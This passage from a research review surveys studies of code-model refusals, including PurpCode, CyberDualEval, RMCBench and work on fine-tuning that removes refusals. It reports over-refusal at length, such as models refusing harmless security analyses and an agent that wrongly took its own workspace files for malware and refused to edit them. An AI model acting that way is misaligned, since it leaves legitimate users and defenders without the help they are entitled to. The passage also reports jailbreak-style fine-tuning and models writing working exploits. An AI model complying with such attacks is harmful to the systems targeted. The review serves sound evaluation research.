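*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to plausibly legitimate code requests. The researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 family both to write secure code and to refuse help with attacks. In the first stage, rule learning, the models imitated reasoning that considers the user's intent, checks the relevant security rules and decides whether to help with all or part of the request. The researchers kept only examples whose final answers passed automatic checks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the models practised on about 78,000 prompts designed to produce insecure code, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks, 11,000 basic security questions and 8,000 malicious requests.

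Liu and colleagues tested each stage on a 14-billion-parameter model. Their over-refusal tests included 750 benign requests from CyberSecEval for code that could look malicious, and XSCode, their own set of 589 harmless coding requests containing security keywords. On XSCode, an answer counted only if the code was also secure. In a separate CyberSecEval test, they gave the model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. They also trained the same starting model with SafeCoder and ProSec, two earlier methods for teaching models to write secure code.

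| Test | Original | PurpCode: rule learning | PurpCode: reinforcement learning | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign security requests answered | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% | 26.3% | 94.3% |
| XSCode requests answered with secure code | 83.9% | 84.7% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| Safe responses to cyberattack requests | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 82.5% |
| Safe responses to malicious red-team prompts | 96.1% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
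| Ordinary coding tasks solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 48.8% | 82.3% |

Over the two PurpCode stages, the model's failures on the 750 benign requests fell from about 74 to 16. Its unsafe responses to the 1,000 cyberattack requests rose from about 9 to 38. Liu and colleagues attribute this rise to randomness because nearly all models score close to 100% on the test. They also saw a slight improvement at 32 billion parameters. The rise is too large to be chance variation between test prompts, but another training run might not reproduce it. The 32-billion-parameter model refused far more of the benign requests after rule learning than before, so that stage had an inconsistent effect.

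ProSec uses preference training on pairs of secure and insecure code to reduce accidental bugs. After this training, the model gave about 175 unsafe responses to the 1,000 cyberattack requests, up from 9, and answered more of the benign requests. This result would be expected if preference training on useful code weakened refusal. But safety on the red-team prompts did not fall, and the comparison involves only one model, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

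Many of SafeCoder's apparent refusals may have been bad answers. It was scored as answering only about a quarter of the benign requests, but the judging model counted every response it didn't consider appropriate as over-refusal, including irrelevant and unsafe ones. SafeCoder's ability to solve ordinary coding tasks also collapsed.

PurpCode's reward shows how a developer can unintentionally teach a model to refuse code requests. At first, answers earned 1 if they passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model learned that an answer without code always passed the security check. Liu and colleagues therefore cut the reward for a refusal to 0.8 in secure-coding tasks, while secure code still earned 1 and vulnerable code earned 0. Writing code then has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the code has more than an 80% chance of being secure.

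The training algorithm can make this small difference more powerful than it looks. It samples several answers to each request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, divided by the standard deviation:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If half the answers in a group are secure programs with a reward of 1 and half are refusals with a reward of 0.8, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the programs get an advantage of +1 and the refusals −1. If half are secure programs and half are vulnerable ones with a reward of 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Training therefore pushes the model equally strongly towards secure code in both groups. This may help explain why refusals of harmless coding requests fell so sharply during reinforcement learning.

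The pressure also depends on whether the request deserved a refusal. One of PurpCode's example requests is for a program that sends email, with an instruction to leave out security measures, and the example answer is a refusal. Someone learning to program might make that request innocently, and a safe completion would supply a secure version.

PurpCode changes the safety rules, the coding tasks and the reward together, so its results cannot isolate the effect of helpfulness. The researchers also wrote the rubric for malicious assistance and used it in both training and testing, although with different judging models. PurpCode's main advantage over the text experiments is that it measures over-refusal on requests for security code.

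### Fine-tuning after release

Some companies let customers fine-tune a released model on their own examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such fine-tuning can undo refusals in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with an average of 52.0% of requests across three malicious-code benchmarks, including RMCBench. After training on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, they complied with 95.1%.

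Harmful training examples could increase compliance with malicious-code requests even when they did not involve code. For one Qwen coding model, general harmful examples increased compliance more than two sets of cyberattack examples did. This is evidence that the effects of training on text transfer to code to some extent, at least when the training data are openly harmful.

Tian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models. It still separated harmful requests from benign ones with a score above 0.97, where 1 is perfect, yet the models complied with 97% to 98% of the requests in one of the malicious-code sets. Over-compliance can therefore persist even when a model has the information needed to recognise harm.

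A model that begins to refuse may still comply. After fine-tuning on cyberattack examples, the Qwen model was at least 90% likely to begin by refusing on 32 harmful requests, but it supplied harmful content for 22 of them.

Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term fits the customer's examples. The anchor term keeps the model's prediction for the first token of its response close to the original model's. It resembles the drift penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it applies only to eight fixed harmful prompts. The refusal term trains the model to complete a standard refusal to those prompts. With both the anchor and refusal terms, average compliance after harmful fine-tuning was 23.0%, less than half the rate before fine-tuning. It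 was 71.9% with only the anchor term and 43.3% with only the refusal term.

Over-refusal was also low, at 2.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 4.3% for the original models. This result seems less reliable than the compliance figures. When Tian and colleagues halved or doubled the weight on the refusal term, over-refusal in the Qwen model rose from 0.4% to 11.7% in both cases. The reported setting was also the one that performed best on the same tests. Oddly, the undefended models refused 59.0% of the harmless prompts while complying with nearly all the malicious ones, although their training examples contained no refusals. The fine-tuning may have damaged the models in other ways, or the judging model may have misclassified some of their answers.

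The judging model scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 as compliance, even though a 3 meant engagement without clearly severe harm. Tian and colleagues checked half the responses by hand and agreed with every decision. Openly malicious requests are easier to judge than the proof-of-concept tasks on which Saebo and colleagues' experts often disagreed, which may explain the perfect agreement. XSTest contains general prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether SafeHold would refuse a defender who needs a vulnerability scanner.

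ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on less extreme data. The 54,928 instructions and responses describe attacks, sometimes in pseudocode, but contain no working malicious code. The researchers then ran automated attacks on the models. Mistral 7B's failure rate under prompt injection (hostile text meant to override a model's instructions) rose from 9.1% to 68.7%. The other three models had similar increases.

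They then rewrote the training data to keep the technical content but add warnings, legal limits and explanations of defensive uses. After fine-tuning on the rewritten data, Mistral's failure rate was 6.3%. The comparison suggests that how answers present security knowledge can matter as much as the knowledge itself. It is weaker evidence about the balance between the two errors, since a model that refused everything would also do well against these attacks. ElZemity and colleagues encountered over-refusal themselves when many commercial models declined to help rewrite the data to make it safer.

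There is much less evidence about fine-tuning on ordinary code. ElZemity and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety, but that study looked at harmfulness in general. ProSec is more relevant because its training data concern secure programming, and the model's safety fell on one of two tests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own codebase therefore has reason to retest refusals, but it can't predict the size of the change from these results.

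### Models with little or no refusal training

Comparing a helpful-only model with its released counterpart would show how much refusal training changes the answers to dual-use code requests. These experiments offer only a rough substitute. Xue and colleagues used an "uncensored" Llama 3 that answered 80% to 86% of harmful prompts, depending on the benchmark. Refusal training with Alpaca as the harmless data reduced this to between 0% and 1.4%. But these were general harmful prompts, and the same training made the model refuse almost every SQL task. Someone had also deliberately removed the starting model's refusals, so it may behave differently from a model that never learned to refuse.

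Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model they describe as helpful-only, to write vulnerable code for PurpCode's training data. In their tests, a version of it nevertheless gave safe responses to 96.8% of the cyberattack requests. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose developers emphasised safety training, scored 99.6% and 99.7%. DeepSeek-R1 therefore gave about 32 unsafe responses per thousand requests, compared with 3 or 4 for the other two.

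All the models received a system prompt with safety instructions, which probably reduced the gap. They also came from different companies and differed in far more than refusal training. DeepSeek-R1, which had the least documented safety training, answered 94.0% of the benign security requests, compared with 92.5% for o4-mini and 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Since it was not the most willing to help honest users, it is hard to attribute these differences to a simple trade-off between helpfulness and refusal.

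### Longer answers and surplus code

Preference training can make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during reinforcement learning from human feedback came from longer responses. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over models that had only been instruction-tuned. Raters may prefer longer answers for their extra information, and the reward model can then learn to favour length itself.

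If a reward model gives higher scores to code with extra features, a model trained on those scores could plausibly answer a request for a crash demonstration with a more complete exploit than the user asked for. But length is a poor measure of how dangerous code is, since error handling, comments and tests can add length without helping an attacker.

The grading scheme for safe completions combines both pressures. It gives its highest helpfulness grade to answers that fully address the request with clear, detailed guidance, while its safety score penalises detail that would help someone cause harm. The safe-completion model's failures were milder, which suggests that such a penalty can limit dangerous detail. However, Yuan and colleagues measured the harm in whole answers and did not separate requested material from additions. A direct test for code would be to ask a model for a demonstration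 that only crashes a program and record whether it adds a working payload.

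## Tests with openly malicious code requests

Researchers can also test finished models by asking for malicious code and counting the refusals. When a request names ransomware or a flood attack, nearly everyone agrees that the model should decline, so the answers are easier to score than answers to dual-use requests. But because the bad intentions are stated openly, these tests don't measure how well a model judges a request that an honest user might make.

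### RMCBench and the models of 2023 and 2024

In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models with 473 requests for malicious code. They collected 392 malware-related repositories from GitHub, had GPT-3.5 summarise what the code did, and corrected the summaries by hand. They used the summaries to write 282 text-only requests. For the other 191, they gave the model existing malicious code and asked it to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another programming language.

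The models refused 28.71% of requests on average. They refused 40.36% of requests written in words but only 11.52% of those that came with code. Llama-2-13B refused most often (48.84%), and GPT-4 ranked sixth.

| Kind of request | Number | Average refused | Refused by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words, with openly malicious terms | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% |
| In words, without such terms | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% |
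| In words, with added text meant to defeat refusals | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Complete a piece of malicious code | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Translate malicious code | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% |

Without the 100 requests meant to defeat refusals, the overall rate would be 26.7%, so they hardly affect the result.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models find malicious requests harder to recognise without the telltale terms. This fits Xue and colleagues' evidence that models learn to refuse particular wording. However, Chen and colleagues split one pool of 182 requests by whether they contained such a term, so the two groups differ in the programs requested as well as the wording. Some descriptions may also sound more innocent than the label. For example, a program that sends heavy traffic to a server could be for load testing, so a model that supplies it has not clearly made a mistake.

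The low refusal rates for code are also hard to interpret. In most of the completion tasks, the researchers removed a section averaging 3.8 lines from a program and counted any completion as harmful, even if the new lines were harmless on their own. The rest of the program was already public, in repositories with at least 200 stars. The completions may therefore have given an attacker little extra help, although a model that completes a visibly malicious program has still failed to act on a clear warning.

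GPT-4 graded all 5,203 answers, and the researchers checked 269 of the grades by hand. GPT-4 correctly identified all 60 real refusals, but of the 38 answers the researchers considered meaningless or irrelevant, it marked 27 as harmful compliance. The refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the compliance rates, which include some answers that would be useless to an attacker.

### How often models comply and how much damage the code could do

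RMCBench covers only malware. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on a wider range of harmful programming requests. Of their 509 handwritten requests, 155 concern malware, and the rest concern copyright violations and unfair or dangerous uses, such as biased code.

Their labels distinguish refusals that offer harmless information from those that don't, and compliance with a warning from compliance without one. The first distinction matters to honest users, who may get what they need from the harmless information, but a warning does not stop an attacker from running the code.

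Larger models were more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers. Models specialised for code were no safer than general ones, and some fine-tuned models did much worse than the models they came from. The models handled malware requests worse than copyright requests, so a single score for all 509 requests would overstate their safety on malware.

RedCode, which Guo and colleagues released in 2024, complicates the finding about size. They tested 19 models and found that more capable ones, such as GPT-4, wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software. As Young and Moody describe in their review, RedCode tests agents, meaning models that can run code and use other tools. One part has 160 requests for harmful software, written as function headers with descriptions. The other has 4,050 tests in which an agent receives risky instructions or code to run in an isolated environment.

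Both findings can be true. Suppose a small model complies with 60% of malicious requests, and 20% of the programs it writes work. A large model complies with only 30%, but 60% of its programs work. The small model then produces working malware for 12% of requests and the large one for 18%. A benchmark that counts only refusals would rank the large model as safer.

RedCode and RMCBench also differ on the effect of code. RedCode's agents rejected risky instructions more often when they were written as code than when the same instructions were in ordinary language, whereas RMCBench's models refused less often when the request contained code. The tasks may explain the difference, since RedCode's agents had to run dangerous code and RMCBench's models had to complete or translate it. Neither result supports a general rule that models are less careful with code.

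### CyberSecEval and the first measure of false refusals

The first release of Meta's CyberSecEval, in December 2023, contained 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the original scoring method used one model to spell out the implications of an answer and another to judge whether the answer was harmful.

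Liu and colleagues found this method too strict, because it often flagged conceptual explanations that nobody could use in an attack. Such errors exaggerate over-compliance, and training a model to pass the test could teach it to refuse explanations. Liu and colleagues used their own judging model instead and found that many leading models now score so close to 100% that the test can barely distinguish them. They call for harder tests.

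The second release, in April 2024, added a false refusal rate, which measures how often a model declines harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones. Developers could then see whether a model had become safer only by refusing more.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made far more errors by refusing benign requests than by complying with attack requests, although one working attack could do more damage than many unnecessary refusals. A system prompt with safety instructions probably pushed both models towards refusal.

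The third release, in August 2024, included a simulated ransomware attack that an agent had to carry out alone. An agent can fail that test because it refuses or because it lacks the skill, so the result is a less clear measure of its willingness.

### Newer models

JAWS-Bench is the closest comparison to RMCBench because it reuses 182 of RMCBench's requests, leaving out those with text meant to defeat refusals. In 2025, Saha and colleagues gave these 182 requests to seven models working as coding agents. According to Young and Moody's review, the agents accepted 61% of the requests on average, and 27% resulted in code that ran from start to finish. The older models tested in RMCBench had complied with about 56% of the same requests.

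The apparent lack of progress may be partly due to the agent setup. Saha and colleagues found that running a model as an agent made attacks about 1.6 times as likely to succeed as prompting it directly. The models and scoring methods also differed. To find out how much the models themselves had changed, researchers would need to run the old and new ones on the same requests with the same tools and judge.

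Small open models still comply often. The five models that Tian and colleagues tested in 2026 complied with 52.0% of requests across three malicious-code benchmarks before any harmful fine-tuning. The leading commercial models do much better on CyberSecEval, so the improvement since 2023 seems real but uneven. It is clearest when large models receive openly stated attack requests in chat, with safety instructions in place.

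Saebo and colleagues' logs showed that, with the newest commercial models, a refusal may come from the provider's filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports filter blocks separately from written refusals. Its tests, which were not specific to code, covered six models, and only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial rate of filter blocks.

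The same study shows how much the scoring method can distort comparisons between current models. A phrase search found refusals in 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers and 7.0% of Opus 5's, a ratio of nearly five to one. Two judging models, which had to agree, found refusals in 20.9% and 11.5%, a ratio of less than two to one. The results differed because GPT-5 mini often opened with a stock refusal and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in a conversational style that the search missed.

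### Refusing to explain an attack but writing the code

In their review, Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

If this is right, these models refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones. They may refuse to explain to a student how a keylogger works, then write a working keylogger for someone else. It would also mean that developers had wrongly set stricter limits on explanations than on code, since an attacker still has to turn an explanation into a program.

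However, the evidence is weak. The figures come from the reviewers' own companion study, which they describe as unpublished. No published version seems to have appeared as of October 2026, so other researchers can't check the prompts or the scoring.

The choice of prompts could explain part of the gap. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, by Young and Moody (2026), describes a set of prompts collected partly for the companion study. Its 1,554 code requests come from four public sets, but all 388 requests for explanations come from AdvBench, which dates from 2023 and covers topics like fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. When AdvBench first appeared, safety-trained models refused its plain requests almost every time, and some developers may since have trained on them.

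Comparing AdvBench requests for explanations with requests for code from all four sets could therefore confuse the effect of asking for code with the effect of using familiar, blatant prompts. A comparison within AdvBench would avoid most of this problem, and Young and Moody say they chose a single source to allow such comparisons. Without the companion study, it is unclear which comparison produced the published range. The large gaps are worth testing again, but they don't yet establish a general difference between explanations and code.

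### A prompt bank that separates code from knowledge

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combined 6,675 prompts from eight public sets, including RMCBench and RedCode. Five models from different developers labelled each prompt as a request for executable code or for knowledge, and a label needed at least three votes. This produced 4,748 code prompts and 1,923 knowledge prompts.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

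$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the observed agreement between pairs of judges, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. The score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The five judges scored 0.767, which means they achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over chance. On the 3,133 prompts from the earlier version, their majority label matched the earlier panel's 94.45% of the time, although the two panels had only one model in common.

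Kappa can be misleading when almost every prompt has the same label. If 99% are code requests, chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%. Judges who agree 98% of the time would then score slightly below zero. This happened with RMCBench and three other sets in which more than 99% of prompts were code requests. For those sets, Young and Moody therefore report simple agreement, which ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%.

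With the labels, researchers can calculate separate refusal rates for code and knowledge requests, so the results don't depend on the proportion of each in the test set. Suppose a model refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests. Its overall refusal rate would be 51% on a set with four code requests for every knowledge request, and 84% with the proportions reversed.

But the bank doesn't show which requests a model should refuse. The judges decided what kind of answer each prompt asked for, and their agreement doesn't establish whether a model should give that answer. More than two fifths of the code prompts come from ASTRA, which presents malicious aims as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Another 1,377 prompts come from Scam2Prompt and look like ordinary developer requests. A refusal rate for the whole bank would therefore mix openly malicious requests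 with ones that an honest user might send.

### Why refusal rates from different sets don't match

The thirteen prompt sets in Young and Moody's review range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The prompts were written by hand, generated with models, or derived from malware repositories and lists of scam websites. Some sets contain requests for a single program, and others test an agent over many steps. Each set therefore measures a different mixture of tasks.

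The same model can get very different results on different test sets. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini gave safe responses to 99.6% of CyberSecEval's attack requests. On CIRCLE, another of the thirteen sets, it refused 7.1% of risky requests, and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. CIRCLE tests whether a hosted tool will run programs that use up its processor time, memory or disk space. Each task has an openly malicious version and one that could be innocent. A model might reasonably treat some of these programs as stress tests, so a low refusal rate on CIRCLE doesn't mean that the model would help with a break-in.

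Refusal isn't the right response to every prompt that elicits malicious code. Scam2Prompt contains 1,559 harmless-looking programming requests that led models to insert links to scam websites into their code. Across eleven models, malicious code appeared in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases. A good model would write the program without the scam link, whereas refusing would protect the user but leave the work undone. Inserting the link is closer to accidental insecurity than to over-compliance.

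The sets also overlap. JailbreakBench includes prompts from AdvBench, and JAWS-Bench includes prompts from RMCBench, so similar results on two sets may partly reflect shared prompts. The sets also cover malware unevenly. Young and Moody merged their categories into 22 and found many prompts about trojans, spyware, ransomware and phishing, but few about firmware or attacks on software suppliers. A model that had learned to refuse the common categories could do well on most of the sets and still help with the rare ones.

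### Judgement about plausible requests

Al-Kaswan and colleagues discarded dual-use prompts because they wanted to study responses to clearly harmful ones. This makes it easier to agree on the right answer, but it excludes the requests that are hardest for models and most relevant to security professionals, such as asking for a vulnerability scanner without mentioning an attack.

A model that refuses anything mentioning malware could get a perfect score on these requests and still be useless to a malware analyst. Even a model that refuses every declared attacker may give a full exploit to an attacker whose request sounds routine.

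A model can suspect malware even when nobody has mentioned it. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents seven research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code, insisted on a malware check, and refused to edit them. These runs typically ended with no changes to the training program that the agent was supposed to improve.

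## Tests with security tasks graded by danger

Security professionals ask models to find, demonstrate or exploit flaws, but rarely ask for ransomware. The danger of a correct answer varies by flaw. CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues released in November 2026, grades requests by that danger. It measures both refusals of useful work and help with risky work on the same ten models.

### Three requests for each flaw

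The test has 430 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability. Of these, 207 come from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, and 135 come from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits. Another 74 involve memory errors in real software, and 14 come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems.

Each task has three requests, 1,290 in total. In the analysis request, the model receives source code and must find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept request, it also receives a description of the flaw and must produce a minimal demonstration. In the exploit request, it receives the same material but must produce a working attack. Every request starts a fresh session, so refusing one doesn't affect the others.

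The models worked as agents. In 240 tasks, they could practise on a running copy of the vulnerable program, on a network with no internet connection. For 401 requests, the researchers could check the work automatically. They compared analyses with a private answer key and ran demonstrations and exploits against a vulnerable and a repaired version of the program. A demonstration or exploit passed only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one.

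### Scoring the work that remains

CyberDualEval treats every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Proof-of-concept requests fall in between, so each gets a Task Weaponization Score, which measures how close a minimal, correct answer would bring someone to misuse.

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
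| 2 | A limited effect under the attacker's control, such as a small memory overwrite | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs adapting, such as access to internal services | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | Unauthorised access or similar harm, at most after changing a detail such as a file path | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | 193 |

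Level 4 is the largest group. For 45% of these flaws, even the smallest working demonstration is almost an attack.

The three experts who scored the tasks assumed that the demonstration would contain nothing beyond what it needed, and they ignored any purpose a user might state. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The version for ordered scales gives more weight to larger gaps between scores. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The experts' agreement was 0.615, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.560 to 0.665. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions need at least 0.667. Two experts differed by at least two levels in about one in eight comparisons. The experts could also ask to see a model's suggested score before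 submitting their own, which may have raised their agreement. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can reduce some of this noise, but the score of a single task is weak evidence that a refusal was right or wrong.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. They had two open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, try to write exploits for 76 flaws, with and without a working proof of concept.

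| Danger level | Flaws | DeepSeek: exploits without / with the demonstration | MiMo: exploits without / with the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14 / 17 | 11 / 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 / 26 | 21 / 26 |

Both models also used far fewer tokens at these levels with the demonstration. The demonstration's value jumped between levels 2 and 3, where the researchers draw their main line between safe and risky tasks.

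The level 4 result is close to true by definition, since those demonstrations need almost no further work. Level 3 is a better test of the scale, but DeepSeek's gain there was only three flaws. The models also exploited about half of the level 3 flaws without help. The experts judged how much work would remain for a human, but a capable agent may need the demonstration much less.

### Why a nearly blanket rule scores best

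The main measure is refusal quality:

$$Q = \text{correct compliance rate} + \text{correct refusal rate} - 1$$

The correct compliance rate is the share of safe requests that the model answers, and the correct refusal rate is the share of risky requests that it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0. Medical researchers use the same formula, called Youden's J, to judge diagnostic tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies it to biology prompts to show patterns in model behaviour that a refusal rate alone would hide.

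With the line between levels 2 and 3, CyberDualEval has 587 safe requests (430 analyses and 157 proofs of concept) and 703 risky ones (273 proofs of concept and 430 exploits). Consider a policy that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else:

$$Q = \frac{430}{587} + \frac{703}{703} - 1 = 0.733$$

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had the best score of the ten, at 0.724. It behaved almost exactly like this policy, refusing every proof of concept, every exploit and five of the analyses, so it got that score without distinguishing a harmless crash from a working attack.

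The simple policy does well because analyses make up 73% of the safe requests. A model that also answers proof-of-concept requests improves its score only if it can tell the dangerous ones apart. Suppose it answers all the analyses, refuses all the exploits, and answers a share a of the safe proofs of concept and a share b of the risky ones. Its score is then

$$Q = 0.733 + 0.267a - 0.388b$$

To beat the simple policy of refusing every proof of concept, a model has to answer safe ones at more than 1.45 times the rate of risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, answered 96% of the safe ones and 87% of the risky ones. At those rates, a model would score about 0.08 less than if it refused them all.

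Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got the order backwards. It refused 93.0% of the safe proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the risky ones.

### What the models refused and what they could do

Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning the public can use them only through their makers' services. Five of these refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Each of the five refused all 157 safe proofs of concept, which added 27 percentage points to its over-refusal rate. These proofs of concept made up almost all of GPT-6 Astra's over-refusals. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest over-refusal rate, also refused about 209 of the 430 analyses. Those refusals are harder to defend, because the test's rules don't count any analysis as risky at any threshold.

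Opus 5.5's refusals were also very uneven. Its published success rate implies that it correctly completed about 147 of the 190 analyses that the researchers could check. It answered about 221 analyses in total, so it answered at most about 74 of the other 240. The checkable requests named particular files and asked for a structured finding, and few of them came from Vulhub (27 of 190, compared with 180 of the other 240). Either difference could explain the gap, and both suggest that a defender's chance of getting help depended on details that have little to do with danger.

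The three open-weight models almost never refused. Out of 1,290 requests, MiMo refused ten, DeepSeek five and GLM 5.3 none. Their validated success rates were 62% to 68% on safe requests and 59% to 64% on risky ones. By contrast, only two of the closed models, GPT-5.6 Terra (41.4%) and Opus 4.8 (21.6%), completed any risky requests.

Skill can partly make up for refusals. Opus 5.5 completed 78.1% of the safe requests it answered, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. When only level 1 demonstrations count as safe, Opus 5.5 completed more safe requests than DeepSeek, despite refusing far more of them.

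Each model attempted each request only once, so the results have no error bars. This hardly matters for the five models that refused all 860 proof-of-concept and exploit requests. Opus 4.8's 17-point difference between safe and risky proofs of concept is also too large to be chance variation between tasks. But a second run could change the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the simple policy, which comes from five requests, and the order of GPT-5.6 Sol (0.555) and Opus 4.8 (0.554).

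### Filters made almost all of the closed models' refusals

Provider filters and fallbacks produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, and the models themselves wrote only 28. Saebo and colleagues distinguished the two by telling each model to print a special marker if it declined for safety reasons and by logging the providers' policy messages separately.

This makes the results weak evidence about training. The researchers ended a run as soon as a filter acted, so they never saw whether GPT-6 Astra would have refused the exploit requests, offered a safe completion or written the exploits. In 863 of the model's 865 refusals, the run stopped immediately.

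Differences between models may therefore come from their filters. Filters produced all of Opus 4.8's refusals, so its reversed order on proofs of concept doesn't show that the model misjudged the danger. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of 367,169 tokens before a refusal, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, used 1,538. The filter may have acted earlier with the newer model, so refusal rates alone don't show that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious.

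A small additional experiment suggests that filters can hide refusals by the model. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra 50 tasks in two ways, with a fresh session for each request and with one continuous session per task. Filter stops fell from 43 with fresh sessions to 35 with continuous ones, while the model's own refusals rose from 1 to 6. The model may have refused some of the requests that the filter no longer stopped, but a single run with small numbers can't establish this.

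The open-weight results better reflect the models' own behavior, because filters rarely intervened. GLM 5.3 answered all 430 exploit requests, so any refusal training it had did not cover this kind of work. This doesn't show that helpfulness training caused the compliance.

Other researchers have met the same problem. *MobileCybench* (2026) found that a single provider-side block produced all the refusals it identified from two agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The block appeared in 66 runs, and in 11 of them the agent still triggered the vulnerability. The researchers decline to estimate how the agents would have performed without the block. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) avoids the problem by testing models locally, without a provider's filter. Local tests can show the effects of training, but not what paying customers would experience.

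### Where the line falls

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two policies. The figures below follow from the number of tasks at each level.

| Proofs of concept that a model should refuse | Answer analyses only | GPT-6 Astra | Answer analyses and all proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| Levels 2 to 4 | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.565 |
| Levels 3 and 4 (main threshold) | 0.733 | 0.724 | 0.612 |
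| Level 4 only | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.494 | 1.000 |

Anyone who thinks a model should refuse only the level 4 demonstrations would rank GPT-6 Astra below a model that answers every demonstration. The formula also gives a percentage point of either error equal weight, no matter how much harm an attack does or how valuable a repair is. The danger score measures only risk, whereas Linder and colleagues also weigh defensive benefit.

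CyberDualEval counts any help with an exploit as an error at every threshold, which many authorised testers would dispute. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that it is almost impossible to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A controlled attack also lets the tester check that a repair has worked.

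*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules based on the target. A model should always refuse to attack critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids, and always agree to attack contest servers and local practice targets. Everything else depends on context. Under these rules, a model should help with many of CyberDualEval's exploit requests, because the agents worked against practice copies or contest challenges. If every request in the test were acceptable, GPT-6 Astra, which answered 33% of them, would have been wrong to refuse the rest, and GLM 5.3 would have made no errors.

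There is also a good argument for the stricter rule, since most of the flaws come from real software and an exploit that works on a practice copy may work on someone else's unpatched server. That argument is weakest for the 14 contest challenges, whose targets exist only for practice. CyberDualEval's main requests also include no evidence of authorisation, although adding stated roles in a separate test noticeably changed the results for two models.

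### Other tests that score both errors

*Defensive Refusal Bias* can detect only over-refusal, because all its requests came from defenders. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 score both over-refusal and over-compliance, though many of them leave out security code.

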